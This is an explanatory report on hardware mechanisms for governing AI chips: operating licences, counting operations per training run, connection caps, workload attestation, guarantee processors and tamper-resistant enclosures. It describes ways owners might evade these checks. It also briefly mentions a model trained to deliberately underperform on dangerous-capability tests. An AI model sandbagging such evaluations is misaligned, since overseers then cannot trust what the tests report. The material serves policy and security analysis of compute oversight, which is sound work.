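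The blocks would take up little space. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The paper gives no figure for the power they would use, but it says that adding them could complicate the chip's physical layout and would require substantial work from leading chip designers.

Renewing licences takes much more work than in the firmware design. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each chip has 1,000 blocks and that each block receives two licences a day. The same 100,000-chip cluster would then need 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second. Over five years, a million chips would need about 3.7 trillion. The paper gives 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Each random number is 128 bits long, so even with 36 trillion licences, the chance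 that a new number matches an old one is negligible.

The paper estimates that each chip would need to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal. At one 16-byte number per block, that is enough for roughly 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. These amounts are small, but Petrie acknowledges that they may worry the operators of isolated data centres. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a security team couldn't tell by inspecting them whether they contained stolen information.

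More blocks help against an attacker who has to alter each circuit physically, but not against a flaw that all the blocks share. If someone found a way to forge the licensor's signature, they could unlock 10,000 identical blocks as easily as one. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in the same chip. Some would use signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and others would check licences against a long list of secret bits instead of using cryptography. The variety protects against a mathematical breakthrough, though the blocks without cryptography reintroduce stored secrets that an attacker could extract.

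### What exists so far

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a working chip. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari gave a better rating to licensing built on the security features of current chips, which needs engineering rather than fundamental research.

Parts of the idea have commercial precedents. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions on Intel processors. It is better evidence that customers will accept licensed hardware than that the licence would survive an attack, because customers are paying for extra features rather than for permission to use the machine at all. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security demonstrated a scheme that used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according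 to Fist (2024). The scheme controlled access to the model rather than to an AI chip.

### Who should sign the licences?

Proposals differ on who should hold the signing key. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the compute provider authorise chips periodically. Petrie argues that the chipmaker shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because it has a commercial interest in avoiding the bad publicity of refusing customers. He would have a regulator sign the licences and let the chipmaker distribute them from its existing servers.

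Under a firmware scheme, the chipmaker still holds a separate key for signing firmware, and anyone with that key, including the chipmaker, could produce a version with no licence check. Petrie points out that an attacker could steal the key or persuade an employee to sign a modified version. The scheme therefore depends on protecting both this key and the regulator's.

One common suggestion is to require signatures from several parties. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule for regulators, and Ansari describes a proposal to require approval from all or most of a group of governments. If a licence needs k signatures out of a possible n, a thief has to obtain k keys, but n − k + 1 parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With three governments, the options are:

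| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must obtain | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| Any one | 1 | 3 |

Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or most governments could reduce any one party's control over the off-switch. Such a rule would prevent one government from switching chips on alone, but if approval had to be unanimous, any government could switch them off by refusing to renew permission. A country worried about being cut off would want any one of several governments to be able to renew, but that rule makes theft easiest. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise, but it protects a country only if at least two would keep signing during a dispute.

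Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative and says nobody has built a prototype. Unsettled questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. For operating licences, failing to respond has the same effect as refusing, so a government could stop chips by letting its signing office fall behind.

### Lost, stolen and misused keys

If the licensor loses every copy of its key, nobody can issue new licences, and the chips stop when their allowances run out. In the firmware design, the chipmaker could recover by releasing firmware with a new public key. The embedded off-switches have their public keys built into the circuits, so the loss would be permanent. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, in specialised key-storage hardware, though each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

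Anyone who stole the key could sign unlimited licences. Replacing the public key in firmware would protect only the chips that received the update, and an owner using forged licences would have a strong reason not to install it. The public key in an off-switch can't be replaced. Petrie's main remedy is to use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft compromises only part of the supply, though the licensor would then have more keys to manage.

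Even if nobody steals the key, the licensor could misuse it. A government might stop renewing licences during a trade dispute, or demand concessions in return for keeping a country's data centres running. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give another country that much leverage. O'Gara and colleagues warn that centralised control would attract attackers, who could use the enforcement system to disrupt legitimate work. US legislators have also been cautious. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches.

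Better cryptography can't resolve this objection, because the system is designed to let the licensor stop the chips. An agreement could limit the grounds for refusal and give owners a right of appeal. But the chips would enforce a refusal automatically, and owners would have to rely on courts or diplomacy to enforce their rights.

### When an honest owner's chips stop

Chips could also stop because of a network failure, a clerical mistake or a faulty circuit. If one renewal in a million failed, the 100,000-chip cluster would have a failure about every 58 days under the firmware design with 5.8-day licences. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, it would have 200 failures a day. A second attempt would fix many of these, but not those caused by defective blocks. Petrie thinks that the techniques chipmakers already use to test other circuits would reduce the risk. That is plausible,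 but the extra blocks that make the chip harder to unlock also add circuits that can fail.

False alarms could also stop chips from running. To detect tampering with a meter, the firmware design could compare several readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree, but an honest owner with a faulty meter would then lose the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts could be a serious operational problem across thousands of chips.

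The simplest protection is a grace period. Petrie recommends making licences last for days, to allow time to restore communications, and setting up emergency channels such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. The firmware design can also store several licences. With five licences of 5.8 days, an owner could lose contact with the licensor for 29 days before the chips stopped.

A smuggler would get the same 29 days. This matters little for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, so the smuggler would still lose more than 95% of it. A long grace period is a much bigger problem if the licensor wants to stop a dangerous training run in an emergency, because the run might finish before the licences expire. The licensor could reduce this problem by giving larger reserves only to trusted owners, but would then be less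 able to stop the companies most likely to be training the largest models.

Slowing the chip instead of stopping it would protect an honest owner in a different way. Under the RAND study's proposal, according to Ansari, performance would drop to 1% when a licence expires. At that speed, 100,000 chips would do at most the work of 1,000. An operator might be able to save data and find out what had gone wrong, but couldn't keep a busy service running. A milder slowdown would protect customers better but leave a smuggler with a more useful machine. Slowing chips would also be hard to combine with embedded off-switches as Petrie describes them, because a chip whose blocks have shut down produces faulty results rather than slower ones.

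## How can a chip measure or limit what it is used for?

An operating licence determines whether a chip may run, but a licensed chip can run anything. A rule aimed at the training of large AI models therefore needs a measure of the computation itself. This is usually the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that make up most of an AI chip's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats the total number of FLOPs used to train a model as a rough proxy for its capabilities, as the EU's AI Act already does. The paper is part of a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a small trusted processor beside each AI chip.

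### Counting operations

Performance counters on today's chips can record operations, memory access and traffic on the links to other chips, but the owner can reset them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the server can also forge or suppress their readings, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

Confidential computing doesn't currently solve this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode deliberately turns off detailed profiling of the programs on the chip, because fine-grained measurements could leak the data the mode protects. A secure meter would need its own access to the chip's counters, and it would have to report something coarse, such as a total, to keep the owner's work private.

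Power use is harder to falsify than counter readings, because the owner would have to alter the hardware. An existing FlexHEG prototype measures power use at high resolution. Power gives only an approximate count, but it is a useful check on the counters, since an owner would have to falsify both consistently.

A regulator with an accurate count of operations from every chip may still not know what the chips were used for. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre's capacity for inference (running finished models for users) and 20% for training, when all of it is being used to train one model. To detect this, the regulator needs to know how many operations went into a particular model, wherever they took place.

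### Adding up one training run

Petrie and Aarne propose doing this with an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass. The interlocks keep a shared account as the chips work:

1. Each chip powers off for long enough to clear its memory, then starts a session with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. Its interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have affected the data it holds.
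3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, the interlock can issue a signed certificate containing the log.

The total for a result is then

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each c is the highest count for one chip that could have influenced the result.

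Logging each chip's operations in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

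An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would need roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. But a fast network card, at 800 gigabits per second, would take about 0.3 milliseconds to send the log, far longer than it takes to send a message of a few kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some machines could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips. A very large cluster would probably have to do this.

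A chip can also keep computing while it sends a long message, so the attached count may be too low by the time the message ends. The interlock therefore adds a margin to the count in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the increased count.

### Splitting a run into permitted pieces

The obvious way around a limit on operations is to stop just short of it, save the partly trained model to disk, and load it later as "data" for a supposedly new run. The interlock therefore records the size and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that enters from outside. An auditor can then approve the material, for instance after sampling a dataset and checking that people wrote it. The interlock delays any material that an auditor hasn't approved.

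Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would take at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.) If the developer ran the pieces side by side instead, a delay of a few seconds each time the chips exchange results might be enough to hinder them, because chips training one model do so constantly.

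The interlock could let in small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as it kept a running total. This allowance works better against smuggled models than against smuggled text. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a billion words of English take up about 6 gigabytes. If another large model wrote that text, a model trained on it could benefit from operations that never appear in its own count. To catch this, the auditor would have to recognise the text as machine-written.

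The count also doesn't separate training from inference. It includes every operation that could have affected the output, which is appropriate when a model is generating training data for its successor but not when it is running an ordinary chatbot. At the H100's peak of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in under six days. A rule that halted every job at that count would soon stop a large inference service that had never trained anything. Restarting the chips would reset their counts, but the reloaded model would still come with its training log. The rule would need an exemption for inference, and the owner would need a way to prove that a job qualified.

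### Limiting the connections between chips

A cap on connections between chips better separates training from inference. To train one large model, developers divide the model and its data among thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results so that all continue from the same numbers. Slow links leave the chips waiting. Inference also needs fast links, but only among the chips that hold one copy of the model. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips. A company can run thousands of such copies without connecting them, so a cap on the size of a connected group would hinder a large training run much more than a chatbot.

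Encryption can enforce the cap. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which chips will send data to which others. Each chip's trusted processor asks an outside authority to approve its list of partners and supply their public keys. It then generates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to each approved partner. Everything that leaves the chip is encrypted with the session key, so a chip that isn't on the list can't read it. The authority could also set time or bandwidth limits. A decentralised version replaces the authority with a stored table of keys, which removes the need for a central body but also means that no one can refuse approval.

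Each chip uses the same session key for all its partners, which saves work because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips at once. But an attacker who breaks into one chip can then read what its partners send to it and forge messages in their names. Occasional signatures with each chip's permanent private key would expose the forgeries. Network switches that do arithmetic on passing data would also need trusted processors, because they have to decrypt the numbers before adding them.

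Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, the share of the chip's computing power would be

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%.

Blackwell chips can now encrypt this link, and the main measured drawback is slower communication. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut raw bandwidth by 11% to 18% and raised the delay on short messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They reported a loss of about 10% for the collective exchanges that AI jobs rely on, but their figures for the most common one, 156 gigabytes per second with encryption and 185 without, imply a loss of nearly 16%. Nvidia built this encryption to protect customers' secrets, and it limits the size of a cluster only if someone other than the owner controls which chips get keys.

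A connection limit slows a large training run but doesn't cap its total size. A thousand chips working for ten months can do as much computation as 10,000 chips working for one month, and the owner can describe the ten months as a series of unrelated projects. The limit also depends on training continuing to need constant communication between chips. If developers learn to train on separate groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally, each group could stay within the limit while an ordinary network carried the updates between groups.

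### Proving what a training run did

Workload attestation extends ordinary attestation from the chip's firmware to the job it runs. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove how a model was made without handing over the model or its data. It uses an H100 in confidential mode, connected to an Intel processor that can isolate a whole virtual machine from the server's operator.

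For a training run, the system computes hashes of the dataset, the model's design, the training settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. It then trains the model, hashes the result, and collects the H100's attestation. The Intel hardware signs the hashes together with a record of the software that ran. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values from a trusted authority. For example, if an auditor has inspected a dataset and published its hash, the verifier can confirm, without seeing the data, that the developer trained on that dataset.

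Large datasets make this harder, because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could swap records halfway through the run. Training also reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash of a sequence changes with the order. The system therefore computes a separate hash for each record as it reads it, and multiplies them together:

H = h(record₁, 1) × h(record₂, 2) × … × h(recordₙ, n) mod q

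where h is the hash function and q is a very large prime number. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so shuffling doesn't affect the result. Including each record's position reveals whether the owner supplied a different record from the one the system asked for.

The overhead depends heavily on the task and on where the data is located. The table shows the extra time as a share of total running time.

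| Task | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model (GPT-2, 124 million parameters) | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.10–0.19% | 1.40–2.27% |
| Testing those models on a multiple-choice benchmark | 0.93–2.46% | 7.69–11.24% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.44% | 37.64% |

Checking a record on disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, so it adds almost nothing to the running time of heavy work such as fine-tuning but makes up most of it in light work such as preparing data. Proving the answer to a single prompt took between 46% and 66% of the running time, mostly because the system had to compute a hash of the whole model. Over a session of 50 prompts, the share fell to between 4% and 11.4%, so the paper's summary figure of under 11% for common operations is slightly too low. The comparison machine already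 used Intel's isolation, so these figures exclude any overhead from the isolation itself.

Unlike a statistical test, the protocol compares two hashes, which either match or don't. A formal analysis found no way to forge a certificate under the paper's assumptions. These include that the Intel and Nvidia hardware can be trusted and that there are no physical attacks, which is generous when the chip's owner is the adversary. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used only one H100, and they leave proofs of training across many machines to future work.

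A certificate can record much more than a count. It identifies the task, which distinguishes training from inference. A certificate for further training also includes hashes of the models before and after that training, so if an owner splits a run into several jobs, a regulator could trace them back to the start and add them up. But an owner can run a job outside the system, and that job will produce no certificate. Attestation proves that a declared run happened as described. To rule out undeclared runs, a regulator would also need to account for every chip's time.

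### Confidential computing on several chips

This kind of proof can work for large models only if confidential computing can span many chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that it did not yet support jobs on more than one GPU, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy still described multi-GPU work as a gap.

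That is now out of date for chips in the same server. Asad and Grunseid, at Confidential.ai, ran jobs on a server of eight Blackwell B200s, first with confidential computing on and then with it off.

| Job | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on one chip, adapted software | under 1% |
| Inference on four chips, adapted software | about 1.5% |
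| Inference on eight chips, adapted software | about 3% |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | about 13% |
| Training on eight chips, mixture-of-experts model | about 11% |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit numbers | about 24% |

The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. On a single chip, the delay came from encrypting the processor's instructions to the chip and from copying results back, and software changes removed nearly all of it. The remaining overhead comes from encrypting traffic between chips, which is why training slows down more. The multi-chip inference results are for fairly long answers. When the eight chips wrote only 256 tokens (word fragments) per answer, the overhead rose to about 14%.

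Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would accept an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level backing. On this server, the overhead is close to 1–2% for inference but well above 5% for training, so a rule that required confidential computing for every training run would need strong political support.

Ansari's description remains close to the truth for the largest training runs, which need thousands of servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure work across servers, but they explain why it would be harder. Confidential mode stops a network card from reading a GPU's memory directly, as it normally would. The data has to go through the ordinary processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in their tests, while a fast network card can handle about 100. A new standard, TDISP,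 could restore direct access inside the protected area, but their system did not yet support it. Their study measured performance and did not test whether the protection would hold against an attacker.

### Measuring a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues take a different approach, in which the inspector trusts neither the server nor the chip. A remote computer sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is secretly busy with something else, the answer comes late. The paper tests four kinds of puzzle:

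- **Proof of work:** the chip tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target, a search that it can spread over its many processing units.
- **Sequential delay:** each step needs the result of the last, so extra processing units can't shorten the calculation.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the puzzle uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the work in AI models.
- **Memory residency:** the chip stores a large block of random data and must compute a hash from it whenever asked, at unpredictable times.

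The memory test gave the clearest results. With an H100 and a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's main memory than when it was in the chip's own. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory and visibly delayed the answer. The other puzzles also took longer when language models shared the chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

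The three computing puzzles run continuously, so they use noticeable power and slow down the owner's legitimate work. The memory test adds almost no power or delay, but its block occupies most of the memory on a typical 80-gigabyte H100. The test therefore suits a chip that is supposed to be idle or run only small models, since a large model would need that memory.

Monfared and colleagues show that the timings separate on their charts, but they give no rates of false alarms or missed detections and set no threshold for either. The competing jobs in their experiments were language-model inference, so the study doesn't show that the puzzles could be used to distinguish training from inference. An owner could also use a spare chip of the same model to answer the puzzles. The paper includes a method for recognising the type of chip from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this method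 can't distinguish one H100 from another.

### The guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would combine these measurements and act on them through a "guarantee processor", a separate trusted processor that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules on it. Petrie and colleagues would seal the two together in a protective enclosure. Because the guarantee processor would be small and simple compared with the AI chip, its designers could publish its plans. Rival governments could then compare those plans with scans of randomly chosen units, while the AI chip's design stayed secret.

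The guarantee processor could draw on the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. How much of this it can access depends on where its interlock is placed. An interlock beside an H100's memory would have to handle about 3 terabytes per second, which is demanding. One in the network card would be easier to build because it would handle far less traffic. Amazon already uses its network cards as a security boundary between customers. But an interlock there would not capture the data that chips in the same server exchange directly over NVLink.

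Seeing the data isn't the same as understanding the job, because almost any AI workload looks like a long series of matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation, including what data it uses and where the result goes. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. They would like it to be able to check the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If it rechecked one operation in 192, the chance of catching a developer who had falsified n operations would be

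1 − (191/192)^n.

The chance of catching at least one false declaration is about 41% if there are 100 and 99.5% if there are 1,000. A training run involves an enormous number of operations, so even sparse checking should catch large-scale cheating, provided the developer can't predict which operations will be checked. A developer that falsified only a few decisive operations would be less likely to be caught.

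At ten instructions per chip per second and one kilobyte per instruction, the declarations from 100,000 chips would also add up to a gigabyte every second. No single guarantee processor could store the full history of a large run, so each would have to keep a summary suited to the rule it was enforcing. The shared log of operation counts is one such summary, but researchers would still need to devise summaries for many other rules.

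Software could instead classify jobs from their patterns of power, memory and communication. This would be easier to adopt because developers wouldn't have to change their code, but the software could mistake permitted work for a violation. A developer who knew how the classifier worked could also keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest rerunning an updated classifier on old records, which could catch developers who initially escaped detection. This would deter only developers who want to keep their violations secret.

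### Blocking a job and changing the rules

If the developer declares the whole job in advance, the guarantee processor can check it before anything runs. It then blocks forbidden instructions or data from reaching the chip, or withholds the keys that the chip needs to communicate with other chips. This works only if the exact steps are known beforehand. In mixture-of-experts models they aren't, because the content of each piece of input determines which parts of the model process it. For these models, the guarantee processor has to check operations as they happen and stop the job when it finds a violation, after some of the forbidden work has already been done.

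A detailed record of operations could show whether a job was training or inference, since training repeatedly changes the model's parameters and inference doesn't. It wouldn't show whether text from an inference job would later be used to train another model. It also wouldn't cover work on chips without guarantee processors. The results of that work would enter the system as unexplained outside data, which would again have to be handled with auditors and delays.

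Petrie and colleagues also propose rules about the finished model, such as stopping a run when the model scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. The guarantee processor could confirm that the test took place and that nobody changed the score, but it couldn't easily confirm that the test was a good one. A developer might also train the model to score badly on purpose, which they call a very difficult open problem. Rules about operation counts or group sizes are cruder, but a device can check those quantities.

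Because AI methods change quickly, the rules have to change too. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only with enough signatures from the parties in charge, which could be the owner alone or a group of governments. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace all the software than to adjust a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who has to approve the next one. The signatories would have more power than under the multi-party licensing described earlier, because they could add restrictions that the owner did not know about when buying the chip.

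To stop owners from keeping old rules, the guarantee processor could require an update, perhaps every three months, and block any chip that missed one, like CNAS's security module. As with operating licences, the chips would then stop working if the signatories failed to issue an update and had not arranged for the old rules to renew automatically.

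## How are chips protected against tampering?

Every mechanism described so far depends on something in the chip that the owner must not be able to read or change, such as a secret key, a usage meter or the program that checks a licence. There are three kinds of protection against tampering, all found in everyday products.

- **Tamper-evident** products show traces of interference. The foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle keeps nobody out, but a buyer can see if someone has broken it.
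- **Tamper-responsive** products detect interference and react to it. A card reader on a shop counter typically erases its secret keys if someone opens the case.
- **Tamper-resistant** products make interference difficult and costly. A safe will open eventually, so manufacturers rate safes by how long they hold out against a burglar with good tools.

O'Gara and colleagues call a product tamper-resistant if an attack on it is beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all, and tamper-proof if it is beyond the budget of all of them. No existing product meets the second definition, so when Petrie and colleagues call the enclosure in their FlexHEG design tamper-proof, they are describing a goal.

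### What access the attacker has

A remote attacker exploits flaws in a chip's firmware or the software around it, without physical access to the chip. These attacks are easy to repeat because every chip running the same firmware has the same flaw, but the manufacturer can usually fix it with an update. Secure boot and attestation mainly address these attacks.

Someone with brief physical access, such as a dishonest technician, can open a server, connect equipment to exposed wires or swap a part. They have minutes or hours and must leave the machine working so that nobody notices. Encrypting the data on the wires and sealing the case make this much harder.

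An owner with a laboratory and many spare chips has neither of these limits. They can take apart the chip's package, examine the circuits with an electron microscope and alter them with a focused ion beam, which removes or adds microscopic amounts of material. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, pointed out that the usual protections have limits against an adversary with unlimited time with the hardware.

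O'Gara and colleagues say that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to attack chips are getting cheaper. Chipmakers need similar equipment to find manufacturing faults, so nobody can keep it off the market. The chips themselves are getting harder to attack, because their features are smaller and an attacker has to find the right circuit among more layers of wiring. But the same complexity makes it harder for an inspector to find a malicious circuit added at the factory.

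### Defences inside the chip

A chip usually stores its secret key permanently, so a laboratory can look for it even when the power is off. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key by calculating it from tiny, accidental differences between chips. In the most common kind, some of the chip's memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern unique to that chip. The chip reads the pattern and derives the same key each time.

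A PUF therefore protects a key while the chip is switched off. When the chip uses the key, the key passes along wires and sits in temporary storage, where Petrie and Aarne say an attacker with the right probes might read it. This kind of PUF also doesn't protect the rest of the chip, so an owner who couldn't read the key might still be able to alter the meter.

Sensors address attacks that disturb a running chip so that it makes an error at a moment useful to the attacker. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot interferes with the supply voltage while the chip checks a signature. Laser light and abnormal temperatures can also cause errors. With sensors for voltage, light, radiation and temperature, the chip can reset itself or erase its keys when conditions leave the normal range. Designers can spread many independent sensors around the chip, so that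 disabling one isn't enough.

Redundant logic protects against the same attacks by performing an important check several times and comparing the results, so a disturbance would have to cause the same mistake every time. Petrie and Aarne extend this to whole processors. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and act on the majority result, which would also prevent a back door in one of them from deciding the outcome. If all three had to agree, a single compromised processor could stop the AI chip from working.

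An attacker can learn about a chip's keys just by measuring its power use and timing. Sensors and redundancy don't stop this, so the circuits that do the cryptography have to use nearly the same power and time whatever the key is.

Encrypting memory and links protects data on wires that an attacker could tap. The overhead depends on how much data the wires carry. Petrie and Aarne estimate it at about 3% of an H100's computing power for its fast links to other chips, about 0.5% for PCIe, the standard connection to the server's main processor, and 11% for the chip's own memory. The overhead for memory is a good reason to put the memory inside the protected boundary instead of encrypting everything that passes to and from it. Encryption can't protect the calculation itself, because the chip has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them.

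A related defence is component pairing, in which parts check each other's identity and don't work with parts they don't recognise. This would make it harder for an owner to move an AI chip onto a board without the security features. As a commercial example of the problem, O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

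### Meshes, sealed enclosures and self-destruction

To stop someone from reaching the circuits, designers can surround them with a shielding mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth across every face of an enclosure. A circuit inside continually measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold an electric charge). Drilling or cutting changes the measurement, and the device can respond within milliseconds. Another method is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and monitor changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes, so it may not detect other materials as well.

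The tamper-sensing circuit needs power, and a smuggler could easily unplug the chip, so the enclosure needs a battery that lasts through shipping and storage. In the FlexHEG design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response. An attacker therefore gains nothing by draining the battery, but a battery that runs out on its own has the same effect as a break-in.

Deriving the key from the mesh would remove the need for a battery. The enclosure becomes a kind of PUF, and anyone who cuts into it while the power is off changes the measurements the device uses to calculate its key. The calculation can take seconds, which is too slow to catch an attack on a running device. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has the key, and delete the key if the mesh changes.

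Erasing keys is enough to protect secret data, and it prevents the chip from signing false reports. But an AI chip without its identity key can still multiply numbers. If the aim is to stop an owner from using the chip after breaking the rules openly, the response has to disable the chip as well. Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to do this:

| Method | How it disables the chip | Main difficulty |
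|---|---|---|
| Erase a key | The chip can't decrypt firmware or settings that it needs to run | One leaked, unencrypted copy could revive every chip |
| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently closes thousands or millions of tiny connections throughout the chip | The chipmaker has to design them into the chip |
| Capacitors | A stored charge burns out critical circuits | The enclosure needs space for extra components |
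| Nanothermite | A thin reactive layer on the chip ignites and destroys it | It complicates manufacturing and could be a safety hazard |

Antifuses are probably the best option for a new chip. They use an established kind of memory, and a designer can bury them deep in the chip and make many separate circuits depend on them. Capacitors suit existing designs better, because they don't require changes to the chip.

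If chips destroy themselves when they detect tampering, false alarms are expensive. Even if each chip had one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 100 chips a year. An attacker might also trigger the self-destruction deliberately. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early report on FlexHEG, includes the requirement that nobody be able to do this on a large scale. Otherwise, an attacker could destroy a rival's data centre using a device meant to enforce an agreement.

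### What certified protection looks like

The best-known standard for tamper protection is FIPS 140-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for cryptographic modules (the devices and software that hold keys and encrypt data). Independent laboratories test each product against one of four levels. The levels also cover areas such as software and user authentication, but the physical requirements for hardware are roughly as follows.

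| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A sensing layer on every side that erases keys when anything penetrates it, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The products at the upper levels are mostly hardware security modules, which are cards or boxes in which banks and other organisations keep their most important cryptographic keys. Level 3 products are common, but Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. A certificate shows that a product passed a defined set of tests, but it is much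 weaker evidence that the product would withstand an attacker with a state's resources.

Neither company publishes much about how its protection works, because secrecy makes an attacker's job harder. That secrecy conflicts with FlexHEG's plan to publish its designs so that rival governments can check them. An enclosure with a published design would have to remain secure even against attackers who had the plans.

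### Why an AI chip is harder to enclose

A hardware security module does little computation and handles little data. Its owner can seal it permanently and replace it if it fails. Much of the other research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and similar low-power chips. O'Gara and colleagues say that adapting this research to AI chips may take substantial work.

**Heat.** Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to cross the enclosure. For a flat layer covering the chip, the temperature difference between its two sides is

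ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the power in watts, L is the thickness of the layer in metres, k is how well the material conducts heat, and A is the area of the chip in square metres. The 2024 FlexHEG report applies this to a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres under 2 centimetres of solid copper:

700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43°C.

With the outside of the copper at 20°C, the chip would reach a little over 60°C, which is acceptable. But a mesh needs electrical insulation between its conductors, and copper conducts heat about 2,000 times better than ordinary plastic. By the same formula, a layer of plastic a tenth of a millimetre thick would add more than 400°C. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would therefore need an insulator that is unusually thin or conducts heat unusually well.

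The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and find another way to let the heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a wall of metallised foam that would let air through but block a straight probe. Radio sensing would detect changes to the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, which the densest AI racks already require, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. This keeps attackers from using the pipes as a way in, but adds a heat exchanger and more liquid that could leak where nobody can repair it. High temperatures may also change the tamper sensors' readings, so the designers would have to recalibrate the sensors to avoid false alarms.

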